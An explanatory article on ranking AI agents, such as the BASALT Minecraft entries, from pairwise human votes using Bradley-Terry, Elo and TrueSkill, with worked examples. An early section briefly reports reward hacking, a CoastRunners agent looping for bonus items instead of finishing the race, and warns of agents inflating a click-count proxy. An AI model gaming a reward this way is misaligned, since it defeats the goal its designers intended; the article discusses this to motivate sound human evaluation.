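# Ranking AI agents from pairwise human comparisons of their behaviour

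## What does it mean to rank agents by comparing their episodes?

Pairwise comparison ranks things that nobody can measure directly. People look at two at a time and say which is better, and a statistical model turns their choices into a ranking. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published one of the main models in 1927, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published another in 1952. Researchers now apply these models to AI systems, including agents, which are programs that work at a task through a long series of actions, for instance in a video game or on a computer desktop. Comparison is most useful for agents whose task has no automatic test of success.

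In 2021 and 2022, a research competition called BASALT invited teams to train agents for four tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players roam a world made of blocks and build things in it. One task was to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a paper that documents the competition's data, reproduces the web form on which people judged the 2022 entries. The form shows two videos side by side, labelled left player and right player, in which both players start from the same spot in the mountains. Below the videos are specific questions, such as which player took the better picture, followed by the main question: "Which player is better overall?" The judge picks left, right or draw and has to justify the choice in at least 100 characters. One judge wrote of a waterfall pair that the left player could not even climb the side of a mountain,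 while the right player had not finished the task but at least seemed to know how to get around.

An *agent* is a system being ranked, or a human player whom the organisers include for reference. An *episode* is one recorded attempt by an agent at a task. The *seed* is the number that fixes the starting world of an episode, so two agents with the same seed start in the same world. A *rater* is a person who judges which of two episodes is better, and a *vote* is one rater's judgment of one pair, which can be a win for either agent or a tie (the form's "draw"). Raters don't assign scores. An agent's *score* is a number that a model assigns after the voting, so that differences between scores predict votes.

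### Why nobody can program the verdict

Research on agents usually relies on a reward function, which is code that scores what the agent does. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, point out that the well-known results in Go, Dota and StarCraft all came from domains with a well-defined reward. The task of making a waterfall has no such reward. Code can detect that an agent emptied a water bucket on a slope, but the task also calls for a pleasing picture, and nobody knows how to write "pleasing" as a formula over blocks and camera angles.

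Measurable stand-ins for a goal tend to go wrong once an agent pursues them. Shah and colleagues describe an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle forever collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. In Minecraft, Milani and colleagues use the number of right mouse clicks as a rough count of blocks placed, since an agent that places no blocks has not built a house. They also warn against training on such counts. An agent could click all day and build nothing anyone would call a house. The competition's organisers therefore deliberately left out reward functions. AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, told entrants to look at the instructions given to raters, because those would determine how their agents fared.

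### Why raters compare instead of giving marks

Raters could instead watch one episode at a time and mark it out of ten. Milani and colleagues raise two problems with this. First, partly completed tasks are hard to mark. In attempts like the two in the waterfall vote, it is unclear what mark an agent deserves for climbing competently but never pouring the water. Second, nothing ensures that marks given to different agents are on the same scale.

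The scale also varies from rater to rater. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, observe that even a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people, whereas the meaning of a comparison is unambiguous. A strict rater and a lenient one may be four marks apart on both episodes and still agree on which is better. Comparison also protects against a rater's standards slipping over time, because they judge both episodes in a vote by the same standard. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of ways to train agents with human help, adds that asking people for preferences is more natural where they struggle to demonstrate a task or grade behaviour.

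A mark out of ten holds more information than a vote, which is a single bit when there are no ties. However, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (a different Shah from the organiser of BASALT), shows that under its models the error in the estimated qualities shrinks at the same rate with either kind of judgment, apart from a constant factor. The choice therefore depends on how noisy each judgment is. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks, including relevance rating, in which marks were often significantly noisier than comparisons. Those tasks didn't involve videos of agents, so the finding applies to episodes only by analogy. Comparisons also give better estimates only where their own noise is low enough.

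Comparisons also leave out information. A vote for the left clip does not record how much better it was, and the left clip may still be far from perfect. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points this out and proposes a sliding scale from 0 to 1 instead. In the waterfall vote, the better agent had failed. A ranking built from such votes can have a clear winner that never completes the task, which is a good reason for the form to ask separately whether each player made a waterfall. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, also caution that scores have no meaning apart from the group of agents compared, so it is hard to compare one year's scores with another's.

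Comparisons can also be expensive. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, and many pairs provide little useful information. For example, a careful vote between the two worst agents does nothing to identify the best. Goldberger and Rudi therefore suggest using cheap ratings first to find the plausible candidates, then comparisons to rank them. That seems sensible for agents too, at least when some do little more than wander about. The case for comparison is much stronger when two agents are of similar quality.

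### What lies behind one vote

The difference between the two agents is what a ranking is after. It is only one of the things that decide a vote.

The seed also affects the comparison, because it determines the world and where the agent starts. In the waterfall task the agent starts in steep, often treacherous hills, and some starting points are easier than others. If one agent started on an easy slope and its rival at a cliff, the vote would partly reflect the terrain. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an influential paper on training agents from people's choices between short clips, acknowledges that such choices are harder to interpret when the clips begin from different states. BASALT avoided this by showing both agents on the same seed. That makes each vote fairer, though a particular world may still suit one agent's habits. Using several seeds addresses this,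 and the benchmark now prescribes eleven for each task.

Even then, luck still affects each episode. Many agents choose their actions partly at random, and animals in Minecraft wander unpredictably, so the same agent on the same seed can succeed in one episode and fall off a ledge in the next. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a report on the 2022 competition, describes generating multiple videos of each agent. Adding raters would not serve the same purpose, because even a hundred votes on one pair of videos reveal little about how the agents usually behave, however much they reveal about those two videos.

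Raters differ in expertise, attention and taste. An experienced player may notice that an agent is about to trap itself, while a newcomer sees only steady progress. Two raters with equal knowledge may still disagree on whether a tall thin waterfall is better than a broad one. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues list this variance among the known difficulties of human evaluation. They planned to counter it by collecting a large number of votes and by including a calibration phase in which raters see examples of good and bad attempts.

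The order or position of the videos can also affect raters' choices. An unsure rater may favour the video on the left or the one that played last. An agent that always appeared on the left would therefore gain votes that don't reflect its behaviour. Assigning sides at random spreads this advantage evenly but adds a little noise.

Finally, the vote depends on the question raters are asked. In 2021 the BASALT organisers gave a separate prize for the most human-like agent, judged in the same way as the main prize except that raters had to say which agent behaved more like a human. An agent that builds a fine waterfall with jerky, mechanical movements could win the main vote and lose the human-likeness vote on the same pair of videos. More seeds, episodes and raters will average out luck, but they won't remove a difference caused by the question. Even with the wording fixed, raters may give weight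 to features that the organisers consider unimportant. Shah and colleagues did not think this was a serious problem for a contest, where entrants should aim at what raters will reward, but they thought it would matter in real applications, where the judgments need to track real value.

### From votes to scores

As a running example, suppose people have cast 30 votes on each pair of three agents, A, B and C, with no ties.

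| Agent | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 20 | 24 | 44 of 60 | 73% |
| B | 10 | – | 20 | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| C | 6 | 10 | – | 16 of 60 | 27% |

Here the raw win rates are enough to rank the agents A, B, C, because every pair has met equally often. That changes if we add a fourth agent, D, which presses keys at random and meets only C. Raters see 60 pairs and prefer C in 57 of them. C now has 73 wins from 120 votes, a win rate of 61%, which puts it above B at 50%. C rose because it had an easy opponent. It has not improved, and it still lost to B by 20 votes to 10.

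Uneven schedules like this are normal. In the 2022 competition, the software chose the comparisons with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. This uses raters' time efficiently, but agents do not all face the same opponents, so any fair summary has to account for whom each agent met.

The models do this by giving each agent one score and tying every vote to a difference between two scores. With s<sub>i</sub> for the score of agent i, they assume that

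P(i beats j) = F(s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>),

where F is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. It must also satisfy F(x) = 1 − F(−x), so that the chances of the two agents add up to one whichever of them comes first. Equal scores then give each agent a chance of one half. In the framework of Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, the choice of F is what separates the classic models: Thurstone's uses the cumulative normal distribution, and the Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function, 1/(1+e^-x).

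The table fits this picture. A's lead over C is its lead over B plus B's lead over C, so A should beat C more often than it beats B, and it does, with 24 wins over C and 20 over B. C's 57 wins over D put D far below C. Because D was compared only with C, those wins don't change the gaps between A, B and C in the scores that best fit the votes, so C doesn't gain on B by beating D.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is a convention, and a common choice is to make the scores sum to zero. A chain of votes must also link every agent to every other. Suppose there are four agents, and W has beaten X and Y has beaten Z. These votes don't connect the two pairs, so W could be far better or far worse than Z. If X then beats Y, we have reason to rank W above Z, although neither took part in that vote. Goldberger and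 Rudi use an example of this form to show how a comparison can be informative about agents outside it.

Giving each agent a single score is a strong assumption. Estimating a separate win probability for every pair avoids it but requires more data. The *BEDD* dataset holds 3,049 comparisons of 17 agents across four tasks. Seventeen agents make 136 pairs, so if the comparisons were spread evenly, each pair would have between five and six per task, too few to estimate its win probability well. With one score per agent, there are only 16 differences to estimate, but the model cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

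### Results that a person decides

The waterfall agents each work alone in separate copies of the world, and a comparison has no result until a rater watches both recordings and picks one. The BASALT organisers call these comparisons "matches", which agents "win" or "lose", and the Elo rating began as a system for chess players. In chess, the rules settle who won, so anyone who replays the moves will reach the same result. Shah and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal that other people might judge the same videos differently. They hoped a second run would produce similar results, which is a weaker standard than a chess result meets.

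Recorded episodes have a practical advantage over live games because they can be reused. A researcher can compare a new agent with the stored videos of the 17 agents in *BEDD* without running any of the old ones again. But chance events in a recording can affect every comparison that uses it. If an agent slipped off a ledge in one recording and that recording is used in ten votes, the single accident can lead to ten losses, and a model that treats the votes as independent will count them as ten separate pieces of evidence against the agent.

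## How do Bradley-Terry and Elo turn votes into scores?

In the Bradley-Terry model, agent i beats agent j with probability 1/(1+e^-(s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>)). The arithmetic is easier if we replace each score with a positive number, the agent's *strength*, π<sub>i</sub> = e^(s<sub>i</sub>). The same probability then becomes

P(i beats j) = π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>).

In the Bradley-Terry model, an agent's odds of beating a rival (the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss) equal the ratio of their strengths. An agent twice as strong as its rival has odds of 2 to 1, so it wins two votes in three. The difference between their scores is the logarithm of those odds. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this model in 1929, as Newman recounts in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered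 it.

### Fitting the strengths

Let w<sub>ij</sub> be the number of votes in which i beat j. If the votes are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the probabilities of the single votes. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is

ℓ = Σ w<sub>ij</sub> ln( π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>) ),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of agents. Maximum likelihood means choosing the strengths that make ℓ as large as possible. In the running example, equal strengths give each of the 90 votes a probability of one half, and ℓ is −62.4. Strengths in the ratio 4:2:1 give −53.2. That gap of 9.2 on a logarithmic scale makes the observed votes about 9,700 times as probable under the second set of strengths.

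Adding a constant to every score multiplies every strength by the same factor, which doesn't change their ratios, so strengths of 8, 4 and 2 work exactly as well as 4, 2 and 1. Newman fixes the scale by making the strengths multiply to one, so that each strength is the odds of beating an average agent. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) sets one agent's score to zero instead. Both conventions give the same predictions, but a score from one table is meaningless in another that uses a different convention.

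At the largest value of ℓ, its slope with respect to every score is zero. For agent i this gives

W<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> n<sub>ij</sub> π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>),

where W<sub>i</sub> is the agent's total number of wins and n<sub>ij</sub> is the number of votes between i and j. The right-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts, so the best fit makes predicted and actual totals agree for every agent. Moving π<sub>i</sub> to one side turns this into a recipe:

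π<sub>i</sub> = W<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> [ n<sub>ij</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>) ].

Strengths appear on both sides of the equation, so it generally can't be solved directly. Zermelo's method is to guess the strengths, put them into the right-hand side, and repeat with the results. If all three strengths start at 1, each agent's denominator is 60/2 = 30, and dividing the wins of 44, 30 and 16 by 30 gives new strengths of 1.47, 1.00 and 0.53. In the second round, A's denominator is 30/(1.47+1.00) + 30/(1.47+0.53), or about 27.2, which raises A's strength to 1.62.

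| Round | A | B | C | Ratio A : B : C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 : 1 : 1 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 2.75 : 1.88 : 1 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 3.50 : 2.04 : 1 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 3.76 : 2.03 : 1 |
| 5 | 1.73 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 3.94 : 2.01 : 1 |

The strength ratios settle at 4:2:1. The model then predicts 20 wins for A over B, 20 for B over C and 24 for A over C, which matches the raters' votes exactly. Real votes rarely fit this well. If A had beaten C by only 20 votes to 10, the best fit would predict 18.4 wins for A over B and 21.6 over C. The predicted win totals would still match the actual ones, including 40 for A, even though A won 20 votes in each pair.

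Zermelo's method reaches the answer from any starting point, provided a finite answer exists, but it can take many rounds. Newman rearranges the same equation into

π<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> [ w<sub>ij</sub> π<sub>j</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>) ] / Σ<sub>j</sub> [ w<sub>ji</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>) ],

and in his tests on simulated tournaments of 1,000 players this needed 12 rounds on average where Zermelo's version needed 1,270. In the running example, two rounds of it already give 4.06 : 1.98 : 1. There is a catch for anyone who programs it. Newman updates the strengths one after another, using each new value at once, and Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, show that the faster version may never settle if all strengths change simultaneously. With a dozen or so agents the choice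 of method hardly matters, since any standard optimiser finishes almost immediately.

Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure on recorded episodes in *RobotArena ∞*. They collected 8,749 votes on pairs of videos in which robot-control programs attempted the same manipulation task in simulation. They left out the ties, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the remaining votes by maximum likelihood, and centred the scores on zero. Fitting the model this way is safe because the log-likelihood, as a function of the scores, has no lower peaks where the optimiser could get stuck.

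### The Elo scale

Scores such as 0.69 are hard to read, so leaderboards usually convert them into Elo points, the scale used in chess. The gap in Elo points between two agents is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their strengths. Since log<sub>10</sub> 2 is about 0.301, each doubling of strength in the running example adds about 120 points. If the average is set to 1500, A has 1620, B has 1500 and C has 1380. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), a paper on language-model leaderboards, gives the same conversion as 1500 + (400/ln 10) × score.

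A 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the stronger agent. With a 100-point gap, the stronger agent should win 64% of votes, and with a 200-point gap, 76%.

Since votes do not record how much better the winner was, a small flaw can produce a wide gap in scores. For example, two Minecraft agents might build nearly identical waterfalls, except that one always leaves a stray block of dirt in the picture. Raters who notice the block might choose the cleaner picture 95% of the time, putting the agents over 500 Elo points apart. An agent that builds a far better waterfall, but only half the time, could have a smaller lead.

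"Elo" can mean either this scale or the method of updating scores described below. Many leaderboards that publish "Elo ratings" use only the scale. For example, *SciArena* (2025), a platform where people compare answers to scientific questions, fits a Bradley-Terry model and calls the resulting coefficients Elo ratings.

### When there is no finite answer

If an agent wins every vote, its fitted score is infinite, because a higher strength always increases the likelihood of those wins. Agent D in the earlier example lost 57 of its 60 votes against C, so its strength is one nineteenth of C's and its score is 512 Elo points lower. If it had lost all 60, its score would have been minus infinity.

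The same thing can happen to groups. Suppose two strong agents each win some votes against the other, two weak agents do the same, and the strong agents win every vote against the weak ones. No agent wins or loses all its votes, but the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two groups' scores grows.

If raters never compare agents from one group with agents from another, the model cannot rank agents across the two groups, because multiplying every strength in one group by ten leaves the likelihood of the votes unchanged. Agents from two years of a competition like BASALT form two such groups unless some agent takes part in both years or raters compare old recordings with new ones.

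L. R. Ford's 1957 paper *Solution of a Ranking Problem from Binary Comparisons* analysed when a solution exists. In the modern statement by Han and colleagues, finite strengths exist, and are unique once the scale is fixed, if and only if the graph of wins is *strongly connected*. The graph has an arrow from each agent to every agent it has beaten at least once, and it is strongly connected if you can follow the arrows from any agent to any other. A chain of votes can be enough to rank agents without meeting this condition. In the earlier example, W beat X, X beat Y and Y beat Z, which was reason enough to put W above Z. But no arrow leads back to W, so those three votes give an order but no finite distances between the agents.

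One remedy is to remove the agents that cause the problem. Newman left three of 66 wild vervet monkeys out of a record of their conflicts to make the network strongly connected. This is a poor solution for ranking agents because it may remove the best and worst ones. A human player included for reference, for example, may well have a perfect record, and readers will want to know how far the best agent is from that player.

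The usual remedy is to add a little information that isn't in the votes. Newman assumes in advance that an agent's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. This has the same effect as giving every agent one win and one loss against an imaginary opponent of strength 1. Every agent then has an arrow to and from the imaginary opponent, so the graph is always strongly connected and all scores are finite. The method also works for groups of agents that were never compared with each other, but the ranking across those groups then depends entirely on the assumption that they are centred on the same average.

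In the running example, the extra votes only shrink each step from 120 points to 117. They affect an unbeaten agent's score much more. If one agent beats another in 30 votes out of 30, the gap under Newman's prior is about 640 Elo points. After 300 wins out of 300, it would be about 1,010.

A penalty on large scores has a similar effect. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* subtracts 0.01 times the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood before maximising it. For the agent with 30 wins out of 30, this penalty gives a gap of about 1,070 points, against 640 with Newman's prior. Both analyses are reasonable and use the same votes, so the size of an unbeaten agent's lead depends mostly on the analyst's choice between them, though its place at the top is much safer. A leaderboard should include that choice alongside its scores.

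### Elo updates one vote at a time

A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once. Arpad Elo's system for chess players updates two scores after every game and then discards the result. Both methods adjust the scores to increase the same likelihood.

Take a single vote between i and j. Let p be the probability the model gave to a win for i, and let o be 1 if i won and 0 if it lost. The vote contributes o ln p + (1 − o) ln(1 − p) to the log-likelihood. With p = 1/(1+e^-(s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>)), the slope of this expression with respect to s<sub>i</sub> works out to o − p, and with respect to s<sub>j</sub> to −(o − p). A gradient step moves each score a short way uphill, in proportion to the slope:

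s<sub>i</sub> → s<sub>i</sub> + η(o − p), s<sub>j</sub> → s<sub>j</sub> − η(o − p).

Here η is the size of the step. In Elo points, this is the chess rule that adds K(o − p) to the old rating, where K is about 173.7 times η. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) uses this equivalence to analyse Elo as online gradient descent, a standard method for learning from data that arrive one item at a time. The difference o − p measures how surprising the result is, so the scores hardly move when a strong favourite wins and move a lot when it loses.

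Suppose A and B have already reached their fitted ratings of 1620 and 1500, and K is 32. Each win for A widens the gap by about 21 points, and each win for B narrows it by about 43. A wins twice as often, so the changes cancel on average. But with a fixed K, the ratings keep fluctuating around the right values however many votes come in, and a published Elo table shows where they were at one moment.

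### Why the order of votes matters

Suppose two agents start at 1500, K is 32, and each wins one of two votes. The first winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16, so they stand at 1516 and 1484. The leader now has a predicted 54.6% chance of winning the second vote. When it loses, 17.5 points move to the other agent, leaving them at about 1498.5 and 1501.5. The agents have identical records, but the one that won last is about 3 points ahead.

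The effect can become large over more votes. In the running example, A wins 20 of the 30 votes and B wins 10. Suppose both agents start at 1500 and K is 32. If all of A's wins come first, A finishes about 80 points behind B. If all of B's wins come first, A finishes about 280 points ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit gives A a lead of 120 points in either case. These orders are extreme, but milder versions happen easily, for example when raters who favour one agent all take part on the first day.

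In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 votes between two competitors with a fixed win probability, then recalculated the Elo ratings with the same votes in different orders. The ratings were stable when the better competitor won at least 60% of votes. When it won close to 50%, a single order often put the wrong competitor ahead, especially with a large K. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 orders made them more stable. The paper is about language models, but the votes in this experiment were simulated, so the result applies equally to AI agents. Order matters for leaderboards because the places people argue about are usually those between close competitors.

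A smaller K makes the ratings jump less but also makes them slower to leave their starting value. Chess federations accept this compromise because players improve and decline, and a rating that gives more weight to recent games reflects these changes. The ability of an agent whose program and weights stay fixed doesn't change. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of language models in Indian languages, points out that the order of comparisons carries no information about the ability of such systems. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, left Elo out of their experiments for the same reason.

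A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes is therefore better than Elo for agents that don't change between votes. The fit takes little computation, doesn't depend on the order of the votes, and doesn't require choosing K. If a team retrains its agent halfway through, the new version should be scored as a separate agent. Elo is still useful for giving a rough score after every vote, which software can use to choose the next pair, and for ranking agents that keep learning while people judge them. If an organiser has only Elo software, averaging the scores over many shuffled orders of the votes is a tolerable substitute for a Bradley-Terry fit.

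A ranking can still be sensitive to a few votes even when their order has no effect. Oyarhoseini and colleagues searched for the most influential votes in a set of 57,477 comparisons of language models and found that reversing just three of them changed which model a Bradley-Terry fit placed first. Random changes had very little effect on the overall order. But under either method, two leading agents with nearly equal scores can trade places if a handful of votes go the other way.

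### What the scores take for granted

Bradley-Terry and Elo give each agent a single score, so odds must multiply along a chain. If A is favoured 2 to 1 over B, and B is favoured 2 to 1 over C, then A must be favoured 4 to 1 over C. An agent that does unusually well against one rival breaks this rule, and circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, break it completely.

The likelihood also assumes that votes are independent, but votes on the same recording are not. Copying every vote ten times would make the evidence look ten times stronger without changing the fitted scores, because predicted and actual wins would grow by the same factor. Copying only some votes would also change the scores.

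The formula also has no term for the rater. If half of all raters always prefer A to B and the other half always prefer B, the model gives the same even odds as if everyone were guessing. This does no harm when every pair has the same mix of raters. But if experienced players judge one pair and newcomers another, the difference between the two groups affects the agents' scores.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the Bradley-Terry model holds in eight large datasets and rejected it in all of them. Seven datasets came from games and sports, including chess, tennis and Scrabble, and the eighth came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. None contained votes on agent episodes. In their basic test, the researchers split the results at random into two halves and estimated the players' scores from one half. They then checked whether these scores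 improved predictions in the other half beyond those of a Bradley-Terry model fitted to that half. If the model were true, the scores from the first half would add nothing. The basic test found no violation of the model for Chatbot Arena and the card game Hearthstone, so the researchers built a different check, which led them to reject the model there too.

With nearly 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a test can detect departures from the model that are too small to matter. It is more useful to measure how well the model predicts despite being wrong, and Elo did respectably. Tang and colleagues scored predictions by average log loss, where lower is better and predicting 50% every time scores 0.693. In tennis, Elo scored 0.624, while a method that estimated a separate win rate for each pair of players scored 0.682. On Chatbot Arena, all the methods they tried scored within 0.002 of each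 other. In Hearthstone, which had only 27 types of deck and about 180 games for each pair of them, separate win rates did slightly better than Elo, scoring 0.685 to Elo's 0.690.

Tang and colleagues explain this pattern by splitting the total error in two. The first part is the error of the best Bradley-Terry fit in hindsight, which never goes away if the model is wrong. The second part is the error from still learning the scores, which is small for a model with one number per agent and large for a model with one number per pair. When votes are scarce, the second part dominates, so the simpler model has less total error. The *BEDD* recordings of Minecraft agents have five or six votes per pair on each task, far fewer than the Hearthstone data, so one score per agent is probably still the better choice there, even though we shouldn't expect that model to be exactly true.

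A model that predicts votes well can still rank agents in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues prove that if every pair of agents is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit to a very large number of votes ranks agents by their average win rates. That order is correct whenever a better agent does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. If some pairs are compared more often than others, the fit can rank agents in the wrong order even when that condition holds and the number of votes is unlimited.

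The Bradley-Terry model can rank agents in the wrong order when raters compare only some of the pairs. In an example with four agents, numbered from best to worst, agent 1 would beat agent 2 in 55% of votes and agent 4 in 85%, and agent 2 would beat agent 3 in 55%, but raters never see these pairs. In the pairs they do see, agent 1 beats agent 3 in 60% of votes, agent 3 beats agent 4 in 60%, and agent 2 beats agent 4 in 80%. The model multiplies the odds along the chain from agent 1 to agent 3 to agent 4, so it estimates agent 1's strength as 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times agent 4's. It estimates agent 2's strength as 4 times agent 4's. Agent 2 therefore finishes 100 Elo points ahead of agent 1, although agent 1 would beat it head to head and do better against both other agents. More votes on the same three pairs would make the ranking look more certain without correcting it.

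The danger is small when the model fits well. Organisers who let software choose the pairs, as BASALT's did in 2022, can check the fit by comparing each pair's predicted and actual wins, and by collecting some votes on pairs the software would have skipped. In the example above, the first check would miss the problem because the model fits the three observed pairs perfectly. A few dozen votes between agents 1 and 4 would probably reveal it, because the fitted strengths predict that agent 1 would win 69% of the time, but raters would choose it 85% of the time.

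## How does TrueSkill turn votes into scores?

TrueSkill gives each agent a mean μ, which is the best estimate of its score, and a standard deviation σ, which measures the uncertainty in that estimate. An Elo rating doesn't include this uncertainty, so a rating of 1620 looks the same whether it comes from five votes or five thousand. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel (2006) developed TrueSkill at Microsoft to match players of similar ability on Xbox Live, an online gaming service. Milani and colleagues later prescribed it for scoring agents on the BASALT benchmark.

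### Skill, performance and luck

TrueSkill separates an agent's *skill*, its underlying score, from its *performance* on one occasion. Skill is fixed but unknown, and TrueSkill represents the belief about it as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Performance is normally distributed around skill, with standard deviation β. The agent with the higher performance wins the vote. The full model also allows for ties, which occur when the two performances are within a set margin of each other.

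If the two skills were known, the chance of a win would be

P(i beats j) = Φ((s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>) / (√2 β)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 is there because both performances vary. At the default setting, an agent whose skill is one β higher than its rival's wins about 76% of votes.

This is Case V of Thurstone's model. Bradley-Terry can be derived in the same way by assuming that the luck in each performance follows a slightly different curve, which replaces Φ with the logistic function. Herbrich and colleagues note that most current versions of Elo use the logistic function because it reportedly fits chess results better.

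The choice between a normal and a logistic curve hardly matters for agents of similar quality. In the running example, A wins two-thirds of its votes against B, and B wins two-thirds against C. The normal curve then predicts that A would win 24.2 of 30 votes against C, and the logistic curve predicts 24. The curves differ more when one agent is far better than the other. If five such steps separate the strongest agent from the weakest, the logistic curve gives the weakest a 3.0% chance of beating the strongest, and the normal curve gives it 1.6%. A few careless votes for a much weaker agent will therefore affect a normal-curve ranking more than a logistic one.

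In video games, β represents how much a player's performance varies between matches. When people judge recordings, β also has to cover disagreement between raters, because the model has no separate term for the rater. TrueSkill treats every vote as a new performance, even when ten raters have watched the same video.

### What happens after a vote

Without ties, TrueSkill updates the winner W and the loser L as follows:

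μ<sub>W</sub> → μ<sub>W</sub> + (σ<sub>W</sub>²/c) · v

μ<sub>L</sub> → μ<sub>L</sub> − (σ<sub>L</sub>²/c) · v

σ² → σ² · (1 − (σ²/c²) · w), for each agent with its own σ.

The result is hard to predict because both performances involve luck and both skills are uncertain. The quantity c² = 2β² + σ<sub>W</sub>² + σ<sub>L</sub>² adds up these sources of variance. Dividing the difference in means by c gives t = (μ<sub>W</sub> − μ<sub>L</sub>)/c. Before the vote, the eventual winner's predicted chance of winning was Φ(t).

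The factor v equals φ(t)/Φ(t), where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t. It is close to zero when a strong favourite wins and grows as the result becomes less expected. The factor w = v(v + t) lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the vote reduces the uncertainty.

As in Elo, each update takes a step that increases the log-probability of the result. The slope of that log-probability with respect to the winner's mean is v/c. TrueSkill uses each agent's own σ² as the step size, whereas Elo uses the same step size for everyone.

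On the Xbox scale, a new agent starts with a mean of 25 and a σ of 8.33, and β is 4.17. When two new agents meet, c² is 2 × 17.4 + 2 × 69.4 = 173.6, so c is 13.2. Because their means are equal, t is 0, v is 0.798 and w is 0.637. The winner's mean rises by 69.4/13.2 × 0.798 = 4.2 points, and the loser's falls by the same amount. Each agent's variance is 40% of c², so it is multiplied by 1 − 0.4 × 0.637 = 0.745, and σ falls from 8.33 to 7.19.

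| Vote | Winner's mean | Loser's mean | Winner's σ | Loser's σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two new agents meet | 25 → 29.2 | 25 → 20.8 | 8.33 → 7.19 | 8.33 → 7.19 |
| They meet again and the same agent wins | 29.2 → 31.0 | 20.8 → 19.0 | 7.19 → 6.56 | 7.19 → 6.56 |
| They meet again and the other agent wins | 20.8 → 26.5 | 29.2 → 23.5 | 7.19 → 6.08 | 7.19 → 6.08 |
| A new agent beats a settled one | 25 → 30.4 | 25 → 24.9 | 8.33 → 6.34 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

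The second and third rows start from the same position, with the first winner as a 76% favourite. Each mean moves 1.8 points if it wins again and 5.7 points if it loses. The ratio of these steps is 3.2, which equals the odds in favour of the expected result.

In the last row, the newcomer gains 5.4 points and the settled agent loses less than 0.1. The settled agent already has many votes, so one more defeat adds little information about its strength. The newcomer gains more than it would against another newcomer because its opponent's strength is well known. As Microsoft Research points out in its guide to TrueSkill, the points one agent gains no longer have to equal the points the other loses.

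These figures leave out ties and the drift term described below. A popular Python package, also called TrueSkill, includes both by default, so it gives 29.396 for the first winner's mean and 7.171 for both σ values.

### The approximation behind the formulas

Bayes' rule gives the exact belief after a vote by multiplying the old belief by the probability of the result at each possible pair of skills. The new belief is no longer a bell curve. It is lopsided, because a win makes very low skills implausible for the winner but does little to rule out very high ones. A second vote would make the shape even more complicated.

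TrueSkill avoids this by replacing each agent's exact curve with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance (moment matching). Of all bell curves, this one is closest to the exact curve as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The means and σ values in the table are exact after the first vote. Errors begin with the second vote, because its update starts from the simplified curves. Each simplification is small, but the errors can accumulate over many votes.

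### Drift is for players who improve

Human players get better with practice and worse after a long break. TrueSkill allows for this by adding a small amount, τ², to each agent's variance before every vote. This keeps σ above zero, so a player's score can still change if they improve after thousands of games. The default τ is one hundredth of the starting σ, or 0.083.

Chess data support the idea that people's skills drift over time. Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2007), in *TrueSkill Through Time*, fitted a version of the model to 3.5 million games played between 1850 and 2006. The model fit best when skills drifted moderately from year to year, and worse when they stayed constant or when each year was independent of the last.

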